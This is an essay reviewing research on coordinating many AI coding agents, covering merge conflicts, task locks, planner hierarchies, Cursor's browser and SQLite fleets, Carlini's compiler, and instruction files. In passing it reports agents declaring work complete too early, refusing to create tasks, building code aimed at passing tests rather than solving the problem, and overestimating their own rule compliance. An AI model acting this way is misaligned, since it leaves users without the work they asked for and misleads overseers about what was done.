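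Agents that also received each other's requests did far better. In 85 percent of their conversations about contradictory tasks, they decided who would write the contested code. Runs with such a decision succeeded 61 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for runs without one. In 15 percent of conversations, one agent did both jobs. Success in those cases comes from giving up the parallel work, much as in Destefanis and Aste's invoice task, where teams succeeded when one agent wrote both rounding steps.

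Even when agents work in turn, the second sometimes deletes the first one's work. Agents overwrote their predecessor's work in 30 percent of hand-offs when they were given the history of earlier edits as well as the current code, compared with 15 percent when they were given only the code. They often mistook edits labelled as another agent's for failed attempts at their own request, but treated unlabelled code as part of the program. A test for the first request would protect the first agent's work better than a record of who wrote what.

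Finished code helps more than additional messages, but a message can work nearly as well if it describes a finished change and arrives before the recipient starts, as in Xia and colleagues' experiment. The two studies' results probably differ because of the messages' accuracy and timing. Xia and colleagues automatically generated a correct description, while Mediratta and colleagues' agents had to describe plans that were still changing.

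### Early checks, forecasts and task records

If agents all wait for each other's finished code, the fleet loses the speed of working in parallel. One alternative is to combine unfinished work in the background. Brun and colleagues built a tool called Crystal that regularly merges developers' committed changes in separate copies, builds the result, runs the tests and reports any conflicts to the developers. Subramanian and colleagues found that a trial merge of two branches takes a median of 0.02 seconds. With 32 agents on one branch each, checking all 496 pairs for textual conflicts would take about ten seconds, but building and testing every pair would take far longer.

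Forecasting conflicts can help decide which pairs of branches to test first. Predicting a conflict whenever two branches change the same files would miss 47 percent of the textual conflicts in Subramanian and colleagues' sample. With a model that also used how far each branch had fallen behind, checking a third of the pairs found 81 percent of the conflicts. Subramanian and colleagues advise against using such forecasts for textual conflicts, since checking every pair takes so little compute. Nobody has shown that the forecasts predict semantic conflicts.

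A fleet can also delay tasks that are likely to change the same files. Subramanian and colleagues simulated this with the recorded pull requests of 97 repositories. Running every task one at a time made the work take 167 percent longer in the typical repository. Delaying only the tasks that a model predicted would overlap avoided 92 percent of the file overlaps and made the work take 65 percent longer. Many file overlaps are harmless, so the 92 percent figure is a poor guide to how many real conflicts the delay would prevent.

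Testing each combination of edits before accepting it seems to work well on small tasks. *Parallel AI Agent Collaboration as Graph-Structured Distributed Block Optimization* (2026) compared ways of merging the work of agents that repaired faulty programs. Conflicting edits arose in 11 of 24 runs. Verifying each merge before accepting it solved all 11, while merging everything solved none. The verified runs typically needed an extra round of work and about twice as many test executions.

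Shared task records prevent a different problem, duplicate work. Sarkar's tool, grite, stores a task list in the Git repository, and agents add entries as they claim and finish tasks. In the experiment with scripted agents, locks alone reduced duplicate work only from 78 to 64 percent. A lock stops two agents from doing a task at the same time, but another agent can repeat the task after the first releases the lock. Agents that also checked which tasks were finished avoided this and completed 8.0 different tasks per round, compared with 3.8 with locks alone and 2.3 with neither.

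The records also reduced what Sarkar calls conflicting edits from 410 to 48, but these were agents overwriting each other's entries in the task list. The experiment involved no code, so it can't show whether the records reduce merge conflicts. In the gift card example, the two agents would have claimed different tasks and checked the list, and the merge would still have broken the program.

### Parallel changes and faults in fleets

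The finding that simultaneous changes often conflict also applies to fleets, because agents work from private copies that go out of date. Researchers have observed these conflicts both in pull requests and in controlled experiments. Git also fails to detect some conflicts between agents, as it does in other projects, although the only evidence on agents comes from tasks designed to provoke such conflicts. In 53 percent of the complementary failures that Mediratta and colleagues analyzed, the changes merged but did not match in a name, an input or the form of the data.

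Perry, Siy and Votta found that files edited in parallel have more faults, but for fleets this is still only a prediction. The effect could be smaller for agents because short tasks leave less time for a copy to go out of date, or larger because a big fleet has many more tasks open at once. A test could record, over several months, how many agents had unmerged changes to each file in a fleet's repository at the same time. It could then compare these counts with later bug fixes, accounting for each file's size and number of changes. If parallel work adds no faults beyond those expected from the number of changes, the fleet's owner has less reason to keep agents out of each other's files and should spend the effort on testing the combined code.

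## Dividing work among agents: locks, planners and coordinators

Agents conflict less when they work on separate tasks, but a fleet needs a way to divide the work and keep two agents from taking the same piece. Two fleets from early 2026 both began by letting agents claim their own tasks. This failed at Cursor, where the agents writing a web browser started as equals and ended in a hierarchy. It worked for Carlini's 16 agents, which wrote the C compiler without a manager.

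### Equal agents and a shared task file

Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes how Cursor's engineers first tried to coordinate many agents. Every agent had the same role and used one shared file to see what the others were doing, claim a task and report progress. An agent had to lock the file before changing it, and no other agent could change it until the lock was released.

Some agents kept the lock too long or never released it. Others failed while holding it, tried to take it again when they already had it, or changed the file without holding it. Even when the lock worked, agents spent most of their time waiting for it, and twenty of them did only as much work as two or three.

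A lock like this limits a fleet's speed whatever its size. Suppose an agent needs 30 minutes per task and holds the lock for 10 of those minutes while it reads the file and decides what to do. Only one agent can hold the lock at a time, so the fleet can start at most six tasks an hour. Three agents that never had to wait would also complete six tasks an hour, and adding more agents would only make the queue longer.

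The engineers then replaced the lock with optimistic writes. Any agent could read the file freely, but its write failed if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was simpler and more reliable because agents could no longer forget to release a lock. But they still avoided difficult tasks in favor of small, safe changes, and no agent took responsibility for a hard problem from start to finish. The fleet could stay busy for long periods without making progress. A better way of claiming tasks could not solve this, because the problem was which tasks the agents chose.

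### Planners, workers and a judge

Cursor next gave agents different roles. Planners explored the code and created tasks, workers carried them out, and a judge decided at the end of each cycle whether the fleet should continue. Lin reports that this solved most of the coordination problems, but Lin's follow-up post, *Towards self-driving codebases*, describes several more redesigns.

In one version, a planner wrote the whole plan in advance and an executor, a lead agent, handed out the tasks. Every cycle took as long as its slowest worker, and the plan could not change when workers discovered new problems. The engineers therefore let the executor do the planning too, and later dropped the judge. The executor then had to explore the code, create tasks, check on workers, review and merge their changes, and decide when the project was finished. It began to pause at random, write code itself,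 refuse to create more than a few tasks, and declare the work complete too early. Lin attributes this to it having too many jobs at once.

The final design separates planning from coding. A root planner is responsible for everything the user asked for and writes no code. It can hand part of the project to a subplanner, which is fully responsible for that part and can divide it again. Each worker does one task in its own copy of the repository, without talking to other workers, and reports its results and concerns to the planner that created the task. At the small shop, the root planner might give billing to one subplanner and orders to another, and the billing subplanner might have one worker fix refunds while another adds gift cards.

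For a time, the fleet also had an integrator, an agent that checked quality centrally and merged the workers' changes. Hundreds of workers had to wait for this one agent, so the engineers removed it.

They also stopped requiring every commit to be free of errors. Under that rule, a single typo could stop the whole fleet, because many agents left their own tasks to fix it and got in each other's way. Without the rule, errors appeared and disappeared at a rate that Lin calls small and constant. Lin suggests that such a fleet needs a separate branch where an agent regularly fixes the remaining errors before a release.

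The fleet eventually ran for about a week without human intervention. In *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, an interview about the browser published by Willison (2026), Lin says that the fleet peaked at about 2,000 agents and that most commits had no merge conflicts because the planners had divided the work well.

Some experimental evidence supports dividing work in advance. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) tested a small conventional program that gives each agent a separate part of the code and merges the results in order of dependency. The program did better than both alternatives in every scenario tested. Agents that got a vague warning after an overlap had appeared did about as well as agents that got no warning.

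### Why claiming tasks worked for the compiler

Carlini's agents claimed tasks by adding text files to the repository. If two agents claimed the same task, Git forced the second to pick another. This is also an optimistic write, but each task had its own file, so agents claiming different tasks did not have to wait for each other.

Claiming probably worked here because of the tasks rather than the number of agents, since Cursor's locks failed with 20 agents and Carlini had 16. Carlini had collected large test suites for compilers, and each failing test gave an agent a separate problem to work on. The tests also showed which problems the fleet had already solved. Sarkar's scripted agents needed such a record as well as locks to avoid repeating work. Tests also make it harder for agents to avoid difficult problems, because a test keeps failing until an agent fixes the cause. Cursor gave its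 agents detailed browser specifications, but an agent has to work out what to build next from a specification.

The same fleet got stuck when its work could no longer be split into separate pieces. Once the compiler passed 99 percent of the tests, Carlini had each agent compile a different small open-source program, which went well. Then the agents started compiling the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, which has to work as a whole. All 16 hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes, so the fleet achieved no more than one agent would have.

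Carlini solved this with GCC, a compiler known to work. A new test program compiled a random selection of the kernel's files with the agents' compiler and the rest, which were most of the files, with GCC. If the resulting kernel worked, the fault was not in the selected files. If it failed, the agent could narrow down the fault by compiling some of those files with GCC too. Agents could then work on different bugs in different files. They claimed tasks the same way as before, so the improvement came from dividing the problem differently.

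Carlini tightened the automatic checks when new features kept breaking old ones, while Cursor relaxed its checks. The difference in speed may explain why. Carlini ran nearly 2,000 sessions in two weeks, or about six an hour, while Cursor's fleet peaked at around 1,000 commits an hour. If a full check takes ten minutes and a fleet can check only one change at a time, it can keep up with six changes an hour but not a thousand.

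These explanations remain guesses. Cursor's engineers mostly used GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, while Carlini used Claude Opus 4.6, and the prompts differed too. Carlini and Lin also reported on systems they had built themselves. Neither ran a control, such as a second fleet that built the same program with the same model but coordinated differently.

### What outsiders found in the code

Both companies published the code, and Lattner (2026), who built the widely used C compiler Clang, reviewed the compiler in *The Claude C Compiler*. Lattner found a coherent structure, almost all of it laid down in the first major commit, and good design documents for the main parts. The design follows established practice, especially that of GCC and LLVM (the project Clang belongs to), and Lattner saw nothing new in it.

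Lattner also found design choices that seemed aimed at passing the tests rather than solving the general problem, and he doubts that the compiler will work well on programs outside its test suite. So the tests that made the work easy to divide also limited what the agents built. Carlini also reports that the compiled programs run less efficiently than those GCC produces with all optimizations switched off, and that the compiler has to call GCC for one step in starting Linux on ordinary PCs.

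Regehr, a compiler researcher, tested the compiler with randomly generated programs. After 11 bug fixes, he found no more incorrect translations in about 200,000 tests from each of two program generators. This is reassuring about correctness, but it doesn't contradict Lattner, who was concerned about how well the design would generalise.

The browser did much worse. *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, January 16, 2026) reported that the published code failed to compile, with 34 errors, and that none of the last 100 commits checked compiled cleanly. One would expect this from a fleet that tolerates errors and has not yet prepared a clean version. Three days later, the repository had build instructions, and Willison got the browser to run (*Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, 2026). It displayed Google's home page and Willison's own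 blog legibly, with obvious glitches. Its JavaScript engine, which runs the programs inside web pages, was unfinished, and an agent had switched JavaScript off.

Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor's AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) scored the browser with the consultancy's own tool. The browser got 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability, in the bottom 5 percent of the systems the firm sees, and 2.1 for architecture because its components depended too closely on each other. The firm estimates that changes would take about four times as long as in a codebase that scores 4.

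Software Improvement Group sells the tool, and the estimate may not apply to agents because the benchmark consists of existing commercial systems. Messy code slowed the agents in Trivedi and Schmitt's experiment much less than studies of people would suggest. But the low architecture score fits Lin's own account. Lin writes that the first version's architecture could not grow into a full browser, and blames the initial instructions. In a later run, agents split the program into many self-contained packages. The code was badly broken at first, but the agents got it working within a few days.

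The reviews suggest that the compiler had a better structure than the browser, but nobody has applied the same measure to both. The compiler was also much smaller. Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026) counted about 106,000 lines, while Lin puts the browser at over a million and Software Improvement Group at over three million. The compiler's coherence may also come from one early session that designed nearly everything, rather than from how the agents later divided the work.

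### Cursor's second fleet

Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, published by Cursor in July 2026, compares the company's old fleet software with a redesigned version. Both versions had to rebuild the database program SQLite in Rust from its 835-page manual, without the original code, its tests or internet access. They used the same models and had the same amount of time. The researchers graded the results with millions of database queries from a test suite the agents did not know about.

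After four hours, the new software's databases answered 73 to 85 percent of the queries correctly, and the old software's answered 11 to 77 percent. The new software's databases all reached 100 percent later. Lin gives the most detail about the pair of runs that used the model Grok 4.5.

| Grok 4.5 runs | Old software | New software |
|---|---|---|
| Commits in the first two hours | 68,000 | About 1,000 |
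| Merge conflicts | More than 70,000 in under two hours | Fewer than 1,000 in four hours |
| Conflicts in the most contested file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Packages in the program | 54 | 9 |

The old fleet made about 70 times as many commits, but most were probably wasted effort. Three of its 54 packages were separate versions of the part that handles database queries. Lin calls this duplication "split-brain design", in which two planners that don't know about each other build the same thing in different ways.

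Software can pass every test despite such waste. With Fable 5 as planner and a cheaper model as worker, both versions of the software eventually passed every test, but the old fleet's database engine had 64,305 lines and the new fleet's had 9,908. An agent working on the old fleet's version later would have six times as much code to search, though line counts don't measure how clear the code is.

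Planners now have to make design decisions themselves and may not leave the same question to two subplanners. If two workers' changes conflict, a third agent now resolves the conflict. Workers can also report a file that has grown too large, and the software then blocks changes to it until another agent has split it up.

The July post contradicts some of the earlier ones. In January, Lin wrote that workers could handle conflicts themselves and gave this as a reason for removing the integrator. By July, Lin had concluded that workers handle conflicts badly, either overwriting the other agent's change or abandoning their own. The new merging agent does part of the integrator's job but runs only when changes conflict, so most changes don't have to wait for it.

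This comparison is better evidence than the January reports because the task, the models and the time were the same. But Cursor's engineers changed many things at once, including the version control system, so nobody can tell which change helped most. The post gives one result per combination of models and software, and results vary from run to run. The only code Cursor published from the experiment comes from a run that used only Claude Opus 4.8. The team graded that run informally and left it out of the comparison, so outsiders can't check whether the new fleets' short programs are also well structured.

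The new fleet cost $10,565 with GPT-5.5 in every role, but $1,339 with Opus 4.8 as planner and Cursor's cheaper Composer 2.5 as worker. The results were similar, which suggests that planning needs a stronger model than carrying out a well-defined task does.

### Other large runs in 2026

Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, was about 535,000 lines of code in the programming language Zig until its developers used agents to translate it into Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how 64 agents did most of the work in 11 days in May. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* puts the cost at about $165,000. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and supplied the model.

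The old program already consisted of 1,448 files, so Sumner could hand them out one by one without a planner. The agents first shared one folder, and within about two minutes they were undoing each other's work. One used a Git command that sets unsaved changes aside, and another used one that discards them. A private copy for each agent would have filled the disk, so Sumner banned commands like these, told agents to commit only specific files, and put groups of 16 in four separate copies of the repository.

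Two more agents reviewed each translated file. Srinivasan and colleagues found that adding reviewers did not reliably make teams perform as well as a single agent, but reviewing a translation is easier because the reviewer can compare the new file with the old one. Bun also had a test suite that did not depend on the program's language. Anthropic reports that its developers used agents to migrate ten packages, including Bun, within a month. Such migrations are close to ideal for a fleet because the old program provides the architecture, the list of tasks and the correct answers.

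In *Persistent Recursive Worlds Enable Autonomous Software Evolution* (Huang, Liang et al., 2026), a hierarchy of agents wrote a C compiler from scratch. Manager agents divided the work by folder. An agent could read the whole repository but write only in its assigned folder, and the manager that had assigned the work reviewed the result before merging it. Each manager checked only the work of the agents directly below it, so the fleet didn't need a single integrator.

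The run took 123.4 hours and 1,019 agent sessions. The researchers could place 1,015 sessions in the hierarchy, and 929 of those contributed commits to the final version. The finished compiler passed all 220 cases in one standard test suite and 32 of 36 in another.

Huang and colleagues' compiler cost $44.38, compared with just under $20,000 for Carlini's, but we can learn little about hierarchies from this difference. Huang and colleagues used a much cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, and tested their compiler on smaller programs such as SQLite, whereas Carlini's can build the Linux kernel. Their compiler also has about 220,000 lines of Rust, twice as many as Carlini's. They built the system themselves and did not run a version without managers.

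### Comparison with human teams

Of the findings from human teams, these runs best support the one that somebody has to be responsible for the whole. When Cursor's agents were equals, they made only small, safe changes, and the fleet improved when one agent had to see the work through. The engineers Greiler and colleagues interviewed worried about a similar lack of ownership. Cursor's planners have real power because they create the tasks and receive the reports, unlike Destefanis and Aste's coordinators, who made no reliable difference.

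Coordination overhead was also high, as it is for people. If 200 workers could all talk to each other, they would have 19,900 possible channels, compared with 200 if each reported only to a planner. Lin compares this with the economist Ronald Coase's explanation of why firms have layers of management. With fewer channels, however, planners can miss each other's work. The three query packages are what Conway's argument would predict for groups that don't communicate, although nobody set up the runs to test it.

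Cursor's agents avoided changing core code even when it needed changing, like programmers who leave a colleague's code alone. Lin attributes this to the agents' training in existing codebases with people watching. Cursor now lets an agent break core code on purpose if it leaves a comment explaining why. Other agents find the comment when their own code stops compiling, then adapt that code.

Human teams usually want someone to approve a change before it enters the main version. Cursor's fleet worked faster without that approval, but it didn't work better without review. The July software uses several review agents, some running on different models, and shows them different material, such as only the finished code or the worker's whole session. Lin suspects that this setup contributed a great deal to the quality of the results, but Cursor has not published a run without it.

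Lin notes that the final design resembles the way some software teams work. Cursor's engineers chose the roles and wrote them into the software after other arrangements had failed. Lin suggests that the structure emerged by itself, since nobody had trained the models for it, but the agents did not form a hierarchy when they could organise themselves.

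## Written specifications and instruction files

In Cursor's final design, workers don't communicate with one another, so a design decision reaches them only if a planner writes it down. Most fleets similarly depend on written text. Specifications describe what a module has to do and what other modules can expect from it, and instruction files hold what every session should know about the project. The evidence is stronger for specifications than for instruction files, mainly because researchers have tested instruction files on outcomes the files were unlikely to change.

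### Hiding a decision behind an interface

Parnas's 1972 paper *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* argues that each module should hide a design decision that is likely to change, rather than correspond to a step the program carries out. This is called information hiding. Programmers working on other modules need to know only the module's interface, which describes the functions they can call, the inputs those functions need and the results they return, but not how they work.

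At the small shop, the billing code could hide the choice of payment company behind the function that the orders code calls to charge a card. This works only if the interface is precise. If it doesn't specify whether the function takes dollars or cents, the orders programmers have to read the billing code, and from then on their own code depends on what they found there.

Human colleagues can often fill in a vague interface from memory, but a stateless agent has only what it can read. When two agents write both sides of an interface at once, neither can read the other's finished code, so each guesses the missing details based on its training. Wang and colleagues' objection that hiding code hinders agents is therefore weakest when agents work in parallel, because the code does not exist yet.

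### Removing detail from a specification

*The Specification Gap* reports an experiment on how precise a specification has to be. The tasks were 51 Python classes, which are groups of functions that share data. Two agents running Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote half of a class's functions without seeing the other half, and a script joined the results. Both agents had to store the shared data in the same form, but the researcher hid the code that sets it up. To provoke disagreement, the researcher told one agent to always use lists, which keep items in order, and the other to always use dictionaries, which find items by a key. For comparison, a single agent with neither instruction wrote the whole class and could see the set-up code.

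The researcher then removed detail from the specification in steps. The figures are the average share of tests that the finished classes passed.

| Content of the specification | One agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full descriptions with examples | 88.6% | 58.2% |
| Full descriptions without examples | 77.8% | 43.0% |
| Simplified descriptions that name no data structures | 66.0% | 36.5% |
| Function names and inputs only | 55.8% | 24.6% |

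In one class, which manages job advertisements, the full description specifies that the function adds a position to the `job_listings` list, while the simplified one contains only "Publish positions". Both agents use a list when given the full description, whatever their preferences, but with the simplified one each follows its own preference and the two halves don't fit together.

The pairs did better with better specifications but stayed about 30 points behind the single agent at every specification level. Part of that gap arose because only the single agent saw the set-up code. When the pairs saw it too, the gap averaged 15.7 points, which the researcher attributes to the difficulty of writing compatible code separately. The two agents still had opposite instructions about lists and dictionaries, though, so a fleet whose agents share the same instructions would probably score closer to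 a single agent. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, showed a similar pattern in three repetitions.

The researcher also tested whether warnings could make up for a poor specification. A conventional program compared the two halves and reported clashes, such as one half treating the data as a list and the other as a dictionary. When the specification gave only names and inputs, the program flagged 30 classes. Of these, 29 failed more than half of their tests, but the program missed 14 others. A third agent then had to merge halves that the pairs had written from names and inputs alone.

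| What the merging agent received with the two halves | Tests passed |
|---|---|
| Names and inputs | 52.7% |
| Names and inputs, with the conflict report | 52.7% |
| Full specification | 88.9% |
| Full specification, with the conflict report | 82.3% |

The reports did not replace the missing specification, because an agent that learns that two halves disagree still doesn't know which one is right. The messages that helped in Xia and colleagues' experiment instead described how the finished code behaved.

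The merging agent scored 88.9 percent, about the same as the 88.3 percent a single agent achieved from the full specification. It may have largely rewritten the classes and used little of the two halves. If so, the specification restored the score, but the parallel work saved nothing. A fleet benefits more from a full specification if its agents have it before they start.

### Declaring interfaces before writing code

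Agents in a fleet can also write interfaces as they work. In *AECP* (2026), a protocol for groups of coding agents, the agent responsible for a module first declares the module's interface in a shared file. The harness then adds stubs (empty functions with the right names and inputs) where the finished module will go, so other agents can write code that uses the module before it is finished.

The finished module may not match its declaration, so a conventional program compares the two and reports any functions with the wrong inputs and any stubs that nobody replaced. This comparison covers only form, so someone would still have to write a test to catch a mix-up of dollars and cents. If the author changes the interface, the harness finds the agents whose work depends on it and makes them read the new version before they finish.

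A standard format can help by forcing the author to be complete. An OpenAPI specification, for example, lists every request a service accepts and every reply it can give. *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (2026) cites BaxBench, a benchmark in which language models write the server side of web applications. Models passed the tests 5.8 to 9.6 percent more often when they received the requirements in OpenAPI than in prose.

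The notation seems to matter less. Tang (2026), in *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation*, wrote the same rules as short tags, brief phrases and full sentences, and found no detectable difference in how often models followed them. The tags made prompts 25 to 30 percent shorter. The gain from OpenAPI therefore probably came from the details it specifies rather than its format.

### Instruction files as long-term memory

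A specification covers one module or task, while an instruction file carries general knowledge about a project from session to session. Ghimire and Damian cite a study in which 68.1 percent of 2,303 instruction files described the architecture. Typically, a file lists the main folders and perhaps a few rules about which part may use which. They also cite a survey of popular repositories in which 74 percent of the instructions gave no reason. An agent can follow such an instruction, but it can't tell whether the instruction still applies after a change, such as the shop switching accountants.

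A wrong entry can do more damage in an instruction file than in other documentation, because every session reads it with no memory of the error from earlier sessions. Ghimire and Damian checked 41,090 references to files and folders in the instruction files of 3,346 open-source projects. About 5 percent pointed to something they couldn't find, but many of these were examples or build outputs, and they estimate that only 2.2 percent were real errors. The rate for README files was similar, at 3.5 percent. Of the references that became outdated when someone moved or deleted code, 61 percent were corrected or removed, mostly in the same commit. The others had been wrong for a median of 59 days when the study ended.

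The files were less reliable about dependencies. The code already broke 33 rules when they were written, and 26 of these conflicted only with code older than the project's first instruction file. Several of the rules described a planned change. One project banned a library that its code still imported in 107 places. Ghimire and Damian recommend marking such rules as goals and listing the known exceptions. They confirmed only 14 new violations in 7,480 later commits. Five were among the 1,728 commits with visible signs of an agent. The rate was 0.29 percent for those commits and 0.16 percent for the rest, but with so few cases the difference could be chance.

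An agent that reads a rule and then finds 107 counterexamples in the code could follow either the rule or the code. *Precedent or Intent?* (2026) tested this with programs in which all six existing endpoints, the addresses where a web service answers requests, followed the opposite of the convention the project wanted. Without guidance, the agents copied the existing code in all 60 runs. With a written rule that took priority over the existing code, they used the wanted convention in 59 of 60 runs. With only a code example, they used it in 38 of 60, and the example's effect depended on the model. For one of the two conventions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never followed the example in 15 runs, while GPT-6 Sol followed it in all 15. In separate runs, the rule worked every time, whether it was in the task description or in the instruction file.

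So a clear rule can override bad precedent, at least in short tasks with one rule. But models can have trouble following rules that conflict with their habits. The models Tang tested followed conventional rules more than 99 percent of the time, but they failed 10 to 100 percent of the time on some rules that prohibited their usual approach. Those were mostly rules about web page styling. The models also overestimated how well they had complied, so asking an agent whether it followed the rules is a poor check.

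Another risk is that agents may follow instructions less well as a session goes on, as they did in a study cited by Ghimire and Damian. *MTAC-IFBench* (2026), a benchmark with several successive requests per task, found that this decline was much smaller for rules in repository files than for rules in the user's messages. This favors putting lasting rules in a file instead of repeating them in prompts.

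### Complexity in projects with and without instruction files

*A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) compares what happened to projects with and without instruction files after they adopted agents. The researchers first built a scale called RAMP from 441 private repositories at 27 companies. Two thirds of these repositories were at level 1, which means they contained no configuration for AI tools. Level 2 adds rules, coding standards or settings, level 3 adds named agents or reusable commands, and level 4 adds workflows that coordinate several agents.

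They then applied the scale to the open-source projects that Agarwal, He and Vasilescu studied. The main comparison covers projects where an agent was the first AI tool, about 214 without configuration and 182 with it. The changes are difference-in-differences estimates relative to similar projects without agents.

| Change after adopting agents | No configuration | Level 2 or higher |
|---|---|---|
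| Complexity | +53% | +27% |
| SonarQube warnings | +24% | +14% |
| Share of duplicated lines | +15% | +14% |
| Commits per month | +38% | +28% |
| Lines added per month | +48% | +69% |

Complexity rose half as much in the configured projects, although they added more code. This difference is uncertain because the 95 percent ranges calculated from the published standard errors overlap, with increases of roughly 21 to 92 percent for projects without configuration and 9 to 47 percent for those with it.

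It is also unclear whether the files caused the difference. The configured projects were more popular and more active from the start, so their developers may review code more carefully or use better models. Only 3.8 percent of them had a configuration file before the month in which they adopted agents, so the files cannot explain what happened in the first weeks. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues note that some teams may have added files because quality was already falling, which would make the files look less useful than they are. They call the findings hypothesis-generating.

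The 40 open-source projects at level 4 are the closest to fleets. Their complexity did not rise detectably, but their share of duplicated lines rose by 31 percent. Carlini and Lin both saw agents build the same thing more than once, which written workflows evidently don't prevent. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues suggest that these projects simply used agents most heavily.

Few teams seem to maintain these files as a memory. In the company repositories, 73.8 percent of the configuration files never changed after the first commit. Public projects may do better, since four in five sets of instructions in the survey of popular repositories had later edits.

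### Trials of instruction files

Controlled trials can separate the effect of an instruction file from the effect of a careful team. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on the same tasks with and without instruction files. For 300 tasks from well-known Python projects, the agents' own tools generated the files. Another 138 tasks came from 12 smaller projects whose developers had written the files themselves.

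Generated instruction files lowered the success rate by 0.5 points on the first set of tasks and 2 points on the second, and raised the cost by 20 and 23 percent respectively. Developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4 points and the cost by up to 19 percent. None of these changes in success rate was statistically significant, but developers' files did significantly better than generated ones.

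The agents responded to the files, using a tool called uv 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more code, which explains the cost. Repository overviews did not help them find the relevant files sooner, probably because agents can search the code themselves. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend leaving out generated files and limiting handwritten ones to requirements that an agent could not learn elsewhere.

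Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, reached a similar result with Claude Code and Codex in 288 runs on 17 tasks. Claude Code passed 53.3 percent of its runs without a file and 55.6 percent with one, while Codex passed 58.8 percent without and 56.9 percent with. The experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect, since it had only a 57 percent chance of detecting even a 30-point difference. But Khatri also examined the near misses and found that the agents lacked skill, not information about the project. In one task, an agent had to renew a login before it expired but instead retried after it had failed, a mistake that no entry in the project's file would have covered.

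A file did help when it held a fact that would take a long time to discover. One project's file included a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With the warning, Claude Code ran the full suite 2.4 times per task instead of 3.7 and finished about 23 percent sooner, although this result is based on five tasks. Khatri also cites a study by Lulla and colleagues in which instruction files made agents faster, so a file can speed agents up or slow them down depending on its content.

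These trials provide little evidence about erosion, because they count a run as successful when hidden tests pass, and code can pass every test while breaking the architecture. In *Precedent or Intent?*, the written rule changed the agents' choice of convention in nearly every run, yet 238 of 240 runs passed the tests with or without guidance, so test results alone would not have revealed the rule's effect. To find out whether instruction files slow erosion, researchers would have to run the same long series of tasks with and without a file and count forbidden dependencies and architectural smells as well as passing tests.

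### When requirements accumulate

*Constraint decay* (Dente, Satriani and Papotti, 2026) tested what happens as structural requirements accumulate. Agents had to build the server side of a blogging site from an OpenAPI description of 19 operations. The description and the tests stayed the same in all 80 tasks, while the structural requirements varied.

At the lowest level, the agents only had to use a given web framework, a library that handles requests and replies. Higher levels added up to three more requirements: a four-layer architecture with dependencies in one direction only, a particular database, and access to that database through a particular object-relational mapper (a library that translates between database tables and the program's own data). A program scored zero if it broke any of its requirements. Otherwise, its score was the share of 291 checks it passed.

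| Model and agent software | Framework only | All requirements | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5, OpenHands | 95.6% | 78.6% | 17.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.5, Mini-SWE-Agent | 88.6% | 58.3% | 30.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, Mini-SWE-Agent | 86.4% | 46.1% | 40.2 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, OpenHands | 73.0% | 27.6% | 45.5 |
| Kimi-K2.5, Mini-SWE-Agent | 85.4% | 53.7% | 31.7 |
| GPT-5.2, Mini-SWE-Agent | 78.2% | 48.0% | 30.2 |
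| GPT-5-mini, OpenHands | 65.8% | 52.2% | 13.6 |
| GPT-5-mini, Mini-SWE-Agent | 51.7% | 23.7% | 28.0 |

The average fall was 30 points. A weaker model, Qwen3-235B, started below 30 percent and ended close to zero. MiniMax-M2.5, Kimi-K2.5 and GPT-5.2 did only 16 of the tasks, but for models that did both these 16 and the full set, the results agreed closely.

The average score fell by 30 points, or 28 without the zero scores for violations, so the agents' programs mostly had the required structure but worked less well. Faulty database queries and misuse of the object-relational mapper were leading causes of the failures.

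Dente and colleagues describe this as a decay from accumulating constraints, but the kind of requirement mattered at least as much as the number. The four-layer architecture lowered scores by 9.1 points on average, while PostgreSQL, a full database server, lowered them by 19.3 and the simpler SQLite by 14.3. Connecting a program to a database would make the task harder however few rules there were. The mapper lowered scores very little, and it seems to have helped GPT-5.2. The model's score fell to 27.1 percent with the architecture and PostgreSQL, then rose to 48.0 when the researchers also required the mapper. They suggest that the extra requirement made it clearer how the program should access its data.

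The framework also made a large difference. Averaged over three models and all levels, agents passed about 50 percent of the checks with Express, Koa and Flask, which leave little implicit. They passed 38 percent with aiohttp, 32 percent with Fastify, 25 percent with Django, 24 percent with FastAPI and 19 percent with Hono. Django and FastAPI rely on conventions that don't appear in the code, so the programmer has to know them already. A fleet faces a similar problem when its architecture isn't written down.

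In another 20 tasks, agents had to restore a missing feature in an existing program that already had the layers, database and mapper. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 50 or 55 percent of attempts, depending on the agent software, and the other models in 13 to 48 percent. The tasks included no version of these programs without that structure, so it is unclear how much of the difficulty the structure caused. All of these models are also several generations old, and the structure may hinder current ones less.

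### A precise interface and general advice

Much of this evidence fits together if we separate text that settles a question from text that only encourages good work. Two agents who read "add to the `job_listings` list" will write code that fits together, while two who read "publish positions" may not. For the small shop, the difference might look like this:

| General advice | Precise interface or rule |
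|---|---|
| Be careful with money. | Every function takes and returns amounts in whole cents. |
| Handle errors properly. | If an order number doesn't exist, the refund function stops with an error and refunds nothing. |
| Keep the modules separate. | No file in users may import from orders or billing. |
| Calculate tax correctly. | Billing rounds the tax on each item, as the accountant requested. |

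Each statement on the right makes a choice that two capable agents could otherwise make differently, and someone can check whether it is true by running a test or searching the code for a forbidden import. The statements on the left don't settle a choice and can't be checked this way. An agent already tends to be careful with money, so telling it to be careful only takes up space in its context window.

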